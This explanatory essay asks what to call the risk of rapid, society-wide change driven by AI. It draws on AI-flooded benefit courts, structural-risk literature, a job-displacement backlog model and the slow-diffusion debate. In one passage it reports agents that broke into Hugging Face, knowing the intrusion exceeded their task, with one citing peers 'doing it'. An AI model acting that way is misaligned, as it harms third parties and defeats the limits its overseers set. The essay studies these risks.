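# Naming the risk of fast, society-wide change driven by AI

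## What is the risk that lacks an agreed name?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could do great harm to a society even if nobody misused it and every AI system did what its developers intended. People need time to retrain, courts to hire judges, and legislatures to rewrite rules, and AI might change the conditions they work under before they finish. The danger is fast society-wide change, meaning AI-driven change so quick and broad that people and institutions cannot adjust in time. Writers on AI have given this danger several names, but none has won general acceptance.

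Suppose a tribunal hears appeals against refused welfare benefits. It receives 100,000 appeals a year and decides about as many (the numbers are invented). Then AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with some independence, make it almost effortless to appeal. Claimants who used to give up now ask an agent to write and submit an appeal, as they have every right to do, and filings rise to 300,000 a year. Twelve months later, 200,000 cases are waiting, which is two years' work, and a claimant whose rent depends on a decision cannot get one. This happens even though the appeals are truthful and competent, nobody acted maliciously, and no program malfunctioned.

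Something milder seems to be under way already. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 recent surges in demand for public services across 11 jurisdictions. They began with 2,288 candidate services and kept a case only if they could see how AI would make requests easier to make, if demand had changed, and if an official or a reputable outside source had blamed AI use for the change. In most cases, ordinary people were acting in good faith, using language models to write text and doing the rest by hand. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits and social insurance, largely attribute a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues judge the harm so far to be moderate, and they say their method cannot establish how much of any surge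 AI caused.

Court statistics from elsewhere in Germany are a reason to take that caveat seriously. New cases in Hesse rose by almost 20% in 2025 after several years of decline, according to Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen (2026). Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) reports that lawsuits in North Rhine-Westphalia rose 9.3% to 66,308, still fewer than in any year from 2014 to 2021. Applications for emergency relief may be rising faster. At one court in that state, they rose 53.2% while all new cases rose 13.4%, according to Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026). The court in nearby Detmold received 11% more cases but ended the year with slightly fewer pending because its judges closed more than came in, according to Sozialgericht Detmold's *Geschäftsentwicklung des Sozialgerichts Detmold im Jahr 2025*. The Bavarian government, in a document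 of the Bayerischer Landtag (the state parliament), attributes a slight rise there to changes in the law and a weak economy. Cases have therefore surged in some places, but AI's share of the increase is unknown. The surge still led the president of the Federal Social Court to warn, in an August 2026 interview with the newspaper taz, that the justice system could seize up.

### Risk, misuse, misalignment and mistake

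A risk has two parts, the likelihood of a harm and its severity if it occurs. Schmitz and colleagues assess public services in this way. A service is more likely to be flooded if capable agents are cheap and if the effort of applying used to keep people away. The damage is worse if the service has little spare capacity or a legal duty to process everything it receives. A flood can be likely without doing much damage. Some authorities have dismissed floods of consultation comments in batches, with little apparent disruption to their work. Courts cannot do this because, as the German judges' association NRV (2026) points out, judges must examine AI-generated submissions carefully too, so claimants may wait longer for a decision.

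The most useful definitions of the familiar kinds of AI risk come from researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort risks by what would reduce them, and for that purpose it matters a good deal who, if anyone, has bad intent. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.)

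Misuse occurs when a user intentionally gets an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. One example is a hacker who uses a model to attack critical infrastructure.

Misalignment occurs when an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a technical sense. The harm must have an "intrinsic reason", a factor present in the system or its training that the system could in principle predict. The model need not be able to put this factor into words. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, to pick it up. An "extrinsic reason" lies in the system's surroundings. For example, a model might tell a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral but has not mentioned it, and nothing inside the model would have revealed the problem.

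That joke is an example of a mistake, in which a short sequence of outputs directly causes harm that the system did not know it would cause. A more serious example is an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. The sequence has to be short so that the surrounding society can be treated as fixed, since society changes over longer periods.

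The tribunal's failure is not misuse, because no user intends harm. It is not misalignment either. A capable agent might well predict that mass appeals will swamp the tribunal, but it produces each output to help someone with a lawful claim, a reason the developer would endorse. Nor is it a mistake, because no single appeal or short run of appeals does the damage. It does fit the fourth area in the DeepMind scheme, structural risk, which covers harms that would still have happened if any one person had acted differently, or if any one AI system had been better aligned or more tightly controlled. However, the same researchers add that the causes of structural harms stretch over long enough periods to leave, in principle, "plenty of time" to counteract them, which is a poor description of a tribunal that fails within a year.

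Calling the agents misaligned because things turned out badly is the kind of backward reasoning that Großmann (2026) argues against in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. If nobody fixes the intended behaviour in advance, almost any bad consequence can count as "unintended" afterwards, and "misalignment" becomes a catch-all word for failure. He imagines an AI system that, in the year 2000, invents the network design behind today's language models, to the delight of its developers. If the design later contributed to some social disaster, anyone judging by outcomes would have to call the original system misaligned decades after the fact. Some writers do use the word in a wider sense that includes harmful collective effects, and the tribunal's agents are misaligned in that sense. But the word then doesn't help an engineer locate the problem, because inspecting the model would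 reveal nothing wrong.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that agents that behave well individually can behave badly as a group. Großmann cites work by Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues, who built both single agents and multi-agent "organisations" from models trained to follow the same written principles. The organisations met business goals more effectively than the single agents but scored worse on ethics. Großmann concedes that neither this experiment nor others like it first showed the individual agents to be perfectly aligned. The tribunal case needs a weaker premise, because it depends on the number of appeals and its outcome would be the same even if every agent were flawless.

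### Speed, scale and the absence of a culprit

A name for what happened to the tribunal could refer to the speed of the change, its reach across society, or its lack of a culprit. These features often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the other two.

A criminal who uses AI to shut down one hospital overnight does harm very fast, but the harm stays within that hospital and has an obvious culprit. A government that spends 25 years building AI surveillance of its whole population changes all of society, but slowly and on purpose. Software that predicts where crime will occur can do harm without a culprit. Police who go to a neighbourhood record more crime there, the software learns from the records, and it sends more police. This feedback loop can escalate even when the records are accurate wherever the police are, as Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed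 in a study that Großmann describes. A single city could drift into this over many years even if every officer and engineer acted in good faith.

"No culprit" means that correcting any one person or system would not have removed the harm. Many people may still share the blame, since somebody set the tribunal's budget and somebody sold the agents. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments tolerate, or even deliberately maintain, burdensome procedures that keep people from claiming what they are owed, and that some companies take a cut of each successful claim and so profit when there are more of them.

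### Five test cases

Whether a name is any good is easier to tell from cases than from definitions. The five below are invented.

- (A) A person uses a model to carry out a cyberattack.
- (B) A model knowingly acts against its developer's intent.
- (C) AI agents acting lawfully for their users file so many appeals that a benefits tribunal stops working within a year.
- (D) Well-behaved AI replaces ten million clerical jobs in four years instead of twenty.
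- (E) Over thirty years institutions hand most decisions to AI, until people cannot take them back.

| Case | Fast? | Society-wide? | Without a culprit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Usually | Usually not | No: the user |
| B | Could be either | Could be either | No: the AI system |
| C | Yes | In part: one institution and everyone who relies on it | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E | No | Yes | Yes |

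Cases A and B already have good names. They are in the list to check whether a proposed term is too broad, because a term for fast, society-wide change would be too broad to use if it also covered an ordinary cyberattack. Case B has a real counterpart. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the evaluation group METR called this a "misalignment incident". Großmann reports that agents recognised the attack was outside what anyone had asked for and carried on. One noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were "doing it".

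Real events don't fit neatly into any of the five. The surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected include fraudulent Brazilian claims for disability benefit, which used AI-generated medical certificates, and a few organised campaigns to swamp an office with information requests or challenges to voter registrations. Far more of the cases involve people honestly pursuing their claims. Shah and colleagues also warn that their four areas overlap and do not cover everything.

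Case C is the hard one to judge on scale, because it involves a single tribunal rather than a whole society, though the tribunal's failure might spread. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a scenario in which citizens' electronic representatives stop engaging with the automated systems that distribute welfare. Officials come to treat criticism as a challenge to their authority, citizens either resign themselves or resist in scattered ways, and the two sides lose any shared way of arguing about who should get what. No one has observed this, but it describes one way the failure of a single service could lead to much wider damage.

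Ten million jobs disappear in both versions of case D, but at 2.5 million a year in one and 500,000 a year in the other. Any extra harm in the faster, four-year version must come from speed. There is reason to expect some because, as *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues, political systems often respond slowly to structural shifts in work, especially when those shifts look like successes of innovation. Case E may be the worst outcome of the five, and Shah and colleagues include a gradual loss of human control among their structural risks. But the change in case E is slow, and thirty years is a long time to notice a problem. Much of the disagreement is about whether D and E should share a name.

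### Why the name matters

A label affects who is asked to act. If officials call the flood of appeals misuse, they will ask the developer to detect and refuse heavy users, although those users are entitled to appeal. If they call it misalignment, they will ask researchers to examine models that have nothing wrong with them. If they call it structural, a developer may reasonably answer that institutions should provide the remedy. Shah and colleagues exclude such risks from their plan for roughly that reason. There are already several different proposals for the German courts. taz reported in November 2026 that the states' justice ministers wanted measures against AI-generated emergency applications, possibly including a fee. NRV suggests an assisted digital route into the social courts. Großmann proposes that AI developers and the affected institutions work together on such floods.

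The label also affects what people measure. Someone looking for misuse or misalignment tests what a model can and will do, but those tests don't count pending appeals. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes that safety reviews ask whether an AI system improves or degrades an institution's capacity to correct its own errors. For appeals, that means examining the tribunal. The surges recorded so far may be the ones that are easiest to see. Schmitz and colleagues point out that officials can often recognise AI-written prose, whereas an agent filling in short boxes on a form looks just like a person, so a surge of such forms would show up only as unexplained demand.

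Different documents put closely related harms under different headings. The DeepMind researchers put theirs under "structural", and the scenario about welfare offices appears under "systemic". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, classes the destabilising of economic and social systems that rely on human effort as a "socioeconomic" harm. The main candidates for a common name are "structural risk", "systemic risk", "transformative AI", "transition risk", "disruption", "gradual disempowerment" and "accumulative risk".

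## When does the speed of change cause harm by itself?

A name that refers to speed is useful only if speed itself causes some harm. Case D lets us check this because its four-year and twenty-year versions remove the same ten million clerical jobs.

### A backlog model

Suppose people and institutions can absorb only so much change in a year. This limit is their adaptation capacity, and the change that has arrived but that they have not yet absorbed is the adaptation backlog. The backlog grows whenever change arrives faster than the capacity to absorb it. If $B$ is the backlog, $a$ the amount of change that arrives in a year and $c$ the capacity, then

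$$B_{\text{next year}} = \max(0,\ B + a - c).$$

In case D, $a$ is the number of clerks who lose their jobs each year and $c$ is the number the economy can re-employ. Suppose there is room for 0.8 million a year. (This figure is invented, like the rest of the case, and the result is an illustration rather than a forecast.)

If 10 million clerks lose their jobs evenly over twenty years, 0.5 million a year need new work. The economy can re-employ 0.8 million a year, so nobody has to wait. If the same losses happen over four years, 2.5 million clerks a year need new work, and the backlog grows by 1.7 million a year to 6.8 million. Clearing it takes another 8.5 years. On a graph, the backlog is a triangle 12.5 years long and 6.8 million people high. Its area is the total time spent waiting, which is 42.5 million person-years, or an average of 4.25 years per clerk.

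More generally, if $N$ jobs disappear evenly over $T$ years, and $T$ is shorter than $N/c$, the total waiting is

$$W = \frac{N^2}{2c} - \frac{NT}{2}.$$

With these numbers, $N^2/2c$ is 62.5 million person-years, which is the total waiting if every job vanished on the same day. Each year over which the losses are spread reduces the waiting by 5 million person-years, until it reaches zero at 12.5 years.

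| Losses spread over | Jobs lost per year | Largest backlog | Extra years to clear it | Total waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.5 million | None | None | None |
| 12.5 years | 0.8 million | None | None | None |
| 8 years | 1.25 million | 3.6 million | 4.5 | 22.5 million person-years |
| 4 years | 2.5 million | 6.8 million | 8.5 | 42.5 million person-years |

Speed can do harm by itself, but only above a threshold. In this model, a change that takes twenty years is no better than one that takes thirteen. "Fast" has to be judged against what people can absorb, and a pace that an employment service handles easily might overwhelm a court.

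The harm from the faster change is the years clerks spend without work between jobs. The change itself is over sooner, because in the four-year version every clerk has a new job after 12.5 years, when some clerks in the twenty-year version have not yet lost their old ones.

### Where the model might go wrong

The least realistic assumption is that capacity stays the same. AI might raise it, for instance by tutoring people for new work or matching them to vacancies. If capacity doubled to 1.6 million a year from the start, the waiting in the four-year version would fall from 42.5 to 11.25 million person-years, and at 2.5 million a year nobody would have to wait. But capacity has to rise in time to help. Colleges and employment offices would have to adopt AI themselves, and they may be slower to do so than the firms that are cutting clerical jobs.

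Capacity might also shrink as the backlog grows. People who are out of work for years lose skills and contacts, and a government that pays more benefits out of lower tax revenue has less to spend on retraining. If capacity falls by 50,000 places for every million people waiting, the four-year burst leaves about 7.5 million waiting and cuts capacity to roughly 0.42 million a year. If jobs then kept disappearing at 0.5 million a year, the backlog would never clear, even though the economy could have kept up with that rate indefinitely without the burst.

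The tribunal in case C raises a different problem, because its filings rise to 300,000 a year and stay there. Suppose it can decide 100,000 appeals in the first year and add enough judges to decide 20,000 more each year. If filings also start at 100,000 and rise by 20,000 a year, it keeps up. If they jump to 300,000 at once, it falls short by 200,000 in the first year and 180,000 in the second, and after ten years 1.1 million cases are waiting. A slower rise helps only if the tribunal uses the extra time to add judges. If the government freezes its budget, a slower rise only delays the failure.

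Finally, some harms depend on how much changes and hardly at all on how quickly. A clerk who finds worse-paid work the next morning adds nothing to the backlog but still loses income, and both versions end with ten million fewer clerical jobs. The slow loss of human control in case E might do enormous harm without producing a backlog. The model also leaves out benefits. Replacing clerks more slowly delays any good the AI systems would do, so the 42.5 million person-years are not by themselves an argument for slowing AI down.

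### What economists expect from faster progress

Economists who study AI have begun to discuss speed as a problem in its own right. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model what happens when AI systems help to build better AI systems, and ask when progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more researchers or computing power. Such progress would be faster than ordinary AI progress, and they think it plausible that the costs of a transition rise with the speed of technological change, for example in labour markets.

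They also expect that regulators, legal systems, democratic procedures and infrastructure might lag behind. Meanwhile, political elites might gain a temporary surge of power and use it to capture the institutions that ought to restrain them. The backlog model misses this harm because it doesn't account for how someone may exploit a delay, with effects that last after the delay ends.

Progress would probably also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, than in messier fields. A few occupations could then have a large backlog while most people noticed little, and a single national figure for capacity would not show that backlog.

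These are informed guesses from the discussion at the end of a theoretical paper, not results derived from its equations. The paper's only precedent for the labour-market claim is the "China shock", the effect on American workers of a rapid rise in imports from China.

### The China shock

David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson measured that effect in *The China Syndrome* (2013). They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people live and work, and used each zone's mix of industries to estimate its exposure to Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007. Imports might also have risen because Americans wanted more of certain goods, so they used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the rise caused by changes in China. The more exposed zones ended up with higher unemployment, lower wages and fewer people in the labour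 force. Chinese competition accounted for about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment over the period.

Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the losses at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011 in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016). That is at most about 200,000 a year, which is a quarter of the capacity assumed in case D and very little for an economy of that size. A backlog model with one capacity for the whole country would therefore predict no lasting harm.

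*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that the surge in imports from China levelled off in 2010, but employment rates in the more exposed areas were still depressed in 2019. Apart from immigrants and people aged 25 to 39, few people had moved away, and many of those who lost factory jobs stopped working altogether. Vacancies elsewhere in the country did little to help them. Whether change is too fast therefore depends on the capacity of a particular place or occupation to adapt, and a modest national rate of change can still be far too fast for a town that makes furniture.

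These studies don't show that speed was to blame. They compare places that had more exposure with places that had less, and nobody could observe the same imports arriving over forty years instead of fifteen. The results fit the claim that a slower shock would have hurt less, but also the claim that losing a town's main industry is bad at any pace. Comparisons between places also don't measure the whole country's gains from trade. Clerical work is less concentrated in particular towns than furniture-making, so AI might spread its damage more thinly. But it might also affect many occupations at once, leaving displaced clerks with fewer jobs to move into.

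### The case that diffusion will be slow

All of this matters only if change arrives quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think it won't. They argued in a 2025 essay that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on their work, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

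The argument allows for AI to have large effects, though it can easily be mistaken for a claim that AI is overrated. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which restates the argument, compares AI to electricity and places its own expectations about AI's effect on labour at the aggressive end of what economists believe. It argues that an invention takes time to have consequences. Developers have to turn a model into a product that works, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws may have to change, which often requires many parties to act together. Each stage limits the pace of change, and a more capable model does little to speed up the later ones. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though everyone can see the drawbacks.

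If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, limits how fast AI changes society, however fast laboratories advance. They add that AI's benefits and harms come when people deploy it, which gives institutions many chances to intervene.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, summarises the dispute well. Language models did most of the drafting, and RAND's researchers directed and checked it. The report lists several things that could slow change, including regulation, liability, the need for robots and infrastructure, and public opposition. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

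The usual reply is that AI might remove the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. Factory owners had to redesign their factories around electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI system might adapt itself to an organisation and learn on the job. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* adds that developers can copy an AI worker as many times as their hardware allows. A transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution might then take decades or less. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. This seems right about obstacles such as licensing laws, but less obviously right about a company's poor organisation.

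Other critics question whether slow change would make AI a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the impacts may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the assumptions behind the slow view, asks whether developers could build human-level AI in an "ivory tower", without experience from real deployments. If they need that experience, slow adoption will hold back capabilities too. If they don't, capabilities can run far ahead of use, and adoption might be abrupt when it comes.

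The tribunal poses a further difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's account, because the speed limits they describe mostly protect whoever is adopting the technology. A hospital that installs an AI system can do so at the pace its staff can manage. The tribunal had no such control, because the adopters were its claimants, who needed only a chatbot and a complaint to bring. Most of the surges in demand that Schmitz, Hammond and Chan collected are of this kind, with individuals adopting AI quickly and an institution facing the results without any say in the timing. Slow diffusion through organisations does little to protect them from these surges. Narayanan and Kapoor do expect surprises, though, and they want institutions that can respond quickly to effects nobody foresaw.

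More facts about the present may not settle the wider argument. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman interview podcast and find where AI optimists and pessimists disagree. On jobs, forecasts made up 47.8% of the root disagreements but only 18.9% of the premises. Current facts made up 7.5% of the root disagreements. The optimists think that new work will replace the old as it has before, while many pessimists think that AI breaks the pattern because it automates thinking itself. People who disagree about that will also disagree about how relevant the China shock and electricity are. Podcast guests are an odd sample, but the RAND report similarly concludes that the question may stay open until far more capable systems meet real obstacles.

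### What is moving fast now

AI capability is growing fast by METR's main measure, the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Sarma and colleagues report that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of acceleration. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, before a correction in March that lowered some recent values by up to 20%. The horizon grows about threefold in a year at the first rate and about seventeenfold at the second. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave an intermediate doubling time of 4.2 months, using a stricter threshold of 80% success. METR now considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short for the newest models.

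The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, also shows rapid improvement. Epoch AI, the research group that produces it, reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 differ by one point.

This is still not the runaway progress that Cunningham and colleagues model. By their rough calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since the time when AI gave them almost no benefit, so even if the report is accurate, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt, the gain is only about 9% a point. They think the gain per point is rising, though, and don't rule out that it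 will reach 15% soon.

AI use is harder to summarise because it depends on what one counts. In late 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* cited an estimate, from a Census Bureau survey of firms, that only 11% of Americans were using AI at work, weighted by employment, and reported that the share had slipped. Use has since risen. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, cites Census figures in which the share of firms using AI went from 18% to 22% in eight months. The 11% and 22% figures are not comparable because only the first is weighted by employment. A rise of four points in eight months is quick for a business technology, but far slower than the pace of the models.

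Surveys with a looser definition find far more use, though much of it is shallow. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 American small-business owners. In 2026, 86% of them used AI, up from 56% two years earlier, but only 18% of the users had fully integrated it into their core operations. Of the users, 84% said AI had not changed the size of their workforce, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added them. The owners had all attended a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they are probably keener on AI than most.

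A broader survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, run from November 2025 to January 2026, had similar results. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), an article in the Japanese technology press, reports that more than 90% of firms said AI had had no effect on employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. That is less than 0.6 million a year, close to the slow version of case D and spread over a workforce of more than 250 million. American employees who answered the same question expected a small increase in jobs.

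Averages like these would also have missed the China shock, which is a reason to look for damage in particular groups. Young workers show some evidence of it. In an August 2026 paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. If AI is the cause, the backlog is forming among people trying to enter an occupation, and a count of layoffs would barely show it.

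Some of the evidence cited for slow effects is getting old. Sarma and colleagues describe a trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools while believing they were 20% faster, and a study that found little effect on Denmark's labour market through early 2024. The programmers' tools dated from early 2025 and are now several generations old. The trial still shows that people judge their own gains badly, which is a reason to be careful with the fourfold figure from Anthropic's engineers. Small early effects are also weak evidence that later effects will be small, since electricity took decades to raise measured productivity but still transformed industry.

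AI capabilities and casual use are currently growing quickly, but deep use inside organisations and the effect on total employment are not. Nothing yet resembles the four-year version of case D. Case C requires much less change, because casual use alone can fill a tribunal's inbox if enough people do it.

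## What does "structural risk" mean, and does it cover fast change?

A tribunal can fail, or ten million clerks can lose their jobs, even if nobody intends harm and no AI system malfunctions. The best-established name for dangers like these is "structural risk". The political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe introduced the idea to discussions of AI in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), an article for the website Lawfare. Other researchers have since used the term in different ways, so whether it covers fast change depends on the definition.

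### The last link in the chain

In 2019 people who worked on AI policy usually divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of an AI system, a definition that covers both misalignment and mistakes.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that this division draws attention only to the last link in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Governments then focus their policies on that link by punishing culprits, restricting obviously dangerous technology and writing ethical guidelines for engineers. But the chain is often much longer, and someone could have broken it earlier.

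Their example is the outbreak of the First World War. Europe's armies relied on railways in 1914, and the train schedules interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent account, this helped push states that mainly wanted to defend themselves into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but if this account is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe while working as designed.

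Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "structure" to mean the environment and incentives that people face. Social scientists contrast it with "agency", what particular people choose to do. Changing a single agent would greatly reduce the chance of misuse or an accident. For example, one might change a malicious person's motives, cut off their access, or make an engineer more careful. When the cause is structural, such a change would leave the risk roughly the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

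The tribunal in case C easily passes this test. If one claimant decides not to appeal, the tribunal still receives 299,999 of the 300,000 appeals, and claimants can switch to another agent if one company stops selling its own.

The test is harder to apply when one agent has a great deal of power. A single finance minister might have saved the tribunal by tripling its budget in time. But if that counted as changing one agent's behaviour, very few risks would be structural, because a sufficiently powerful government could prevent almost anything. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples of single agents are a malicious individual and an engineer. The test is therefore best read as covering people close to the harm and excluding anyone who could redesign the whole situation.

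### How AI changes structure, and structure changes AI

The structure in which people make decisions affects AI, and AI can also change that structure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of the second effect is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. AI might undermine this by processing surveillance data so well that one state could find and destroy another's missiles and submarines. A state that feared losing its weapons would then be under pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. AI would have made the resulting war more likely even if no AI systems were used in it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe didn't claim to know how plausible this was.

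They also mention economic effects, including monopolies and the replacement of workers (the harm in case D). If AI makes spending on machines more attractive than spending on wages, every employer faces the same incentive, and one who resists it won't change much.

They suggest looking for such effects by asking, for example, whether a technology makes it harder to tell attackers from defenders or creates a conflict between private gain and public harm. None of their questions is directly about how quickly the technology arrives.

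Structure can also shape AI. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car's vision system, which commentators had first blamed, had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

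Within a country, legislatures and courts can relieve such pressure by setting rules for everyone, but states have no common authority that can do this. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought the US would adopt fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) makes a broader version of the Uber argument. It uses three earlier technological disasters to argue that AI developers may drift towards failure because of how their organisations work, even if no one is negligent or malicious. They could complete every safety process and still drift, because the same dynamics operate inside those processes.

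In several of these examples, speed matters because a leader has too little time to think, as with a general in 1914 or a president in a nuclear crisis. This is a different problem from that of a society that replaces its clerks in four years and has too little time to retrain them. Still, the railways and the missiles show that a structural cause can do damage very quickly.

### A way of looking at risk, or a kind of risk?

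Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered a structural "perspective" to complement the other two, but it was easy to mistake for a third category of risk. Sam Clarke, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Jess Whittlestone tried to clear this up in a forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. They explain that a structural perspective means looking at how incentives make people, even competent and well-intentioned ones, more likely to do something harmful. One can look at any risk this way, so structural risks don't form a separate group.

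Assigning a harm to a single category can hide part of its explanation. The Uber crash was partly an accident, because the engineers showed some incompetence, and partly the result of bad incentives. Someone who spreads misinformation with a language model is misusing it, but researchers' incentive to build their reputations by publishing their work may help explain how that person got the model.

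For the same reason, Clarke and Whittlestone say, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten self-driving cars crash, and that each crash required both a careless engineer and pressure from management. Removing the pressure would have prevented all ten crashes, and so would making the engineers careful. Structure therefore accounts for 100% of the crashes and carelessness for another 100%. These shares add up to 200%, so they can't be used to divide a budget. One can instead ask how much a particular risk would fall if incentives changed, and whether some other measure would reduce it more cheaply.

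The post does allow for some useful groupings. One is AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash. Another is "non-AI" risks that AI makes worse, such as a nuclear war in which no AI system takes part. The post also allows for defining structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, as long as anyone using that definition says so and admits that the boundary is vague.

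Clarke later became less keen on the vocabulary, writing in a comment under the post that it mostly introduced unnecessary abstraction. He thought that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often a mixture, so it was unclear what it would mean for a harm to be "mostly" one of them.

Many researchers use the term for a category anyway. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks side by side, and cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the last. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes structural risks as risks from how AI reshapes systems, incentives and environments, and says its list of risks for auditors was not designed to cover them. Dafoe himself co-wrote the Google DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues, in which structural risk is one of four areas of risk.

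This drift happens because a company or regulator that divides up responsibilities needs a list of risks, and a perspective is hard to put on a list. But listing structural risk can make it look separate from misuse and misalignment, when the same incentives may be making all three worse.

The phrase also has at least one unrelated use. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) assigns different "structural risks" to different kinds of institution. For example, it links state domination to the risk of surveillance and authoritarian control, and corporate domination to the risk of monopoly. These risks come from giving one institution's way of thinking too much influence over AI, and they don't depend on whether changing one agent would help.

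### What is wrong with calling it an accident?

AI researcher David Krueger made a different objection to the old division in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), arguing that each word misrepresents who is responsible. ("X-risk" is existential risk, which includes human extinction.) "Accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable and so excuses developers who should have known better. "Misuse" suggests that someone wanted the disaster to happen. Krueger thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly by default, as they would any technology whose harms fall largely on other people.

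He concludes that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He recommends Clarke's post as a primer, even though the post says that such proportions make no sense. His claim is easier to defend if it means that better incentives would remove most of the risk. That could be true even if better engineering would also remove most of it.

Much of the discussion under Krueger's post was about what "accident" implies. John Wentworth associated the word with obvious risks that nobody had dealt with, as in industrial accidents. Olivier Coutu wrote that road safety specialists were abandoning the word because it suggests nobody was at fault. Steven Byrnes answered that the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident, a partial meltdown at an American nuclear plant in 1979, blamed many people.

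Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper, thought the terms had the opposite connotations. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing. He wrote that "structural" sounds much more as if no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point. He still worried that if people thought of AI disasters as accidents, they would conclude that developers only had to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that discourage care.

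Shah's remark matters for cases C and D. A company that sells an appeals agent could call the flood of appeals structural to deny responsibility for it. But the company may still have behaved badly, even if its restraint alone would not have saved the tribunal.

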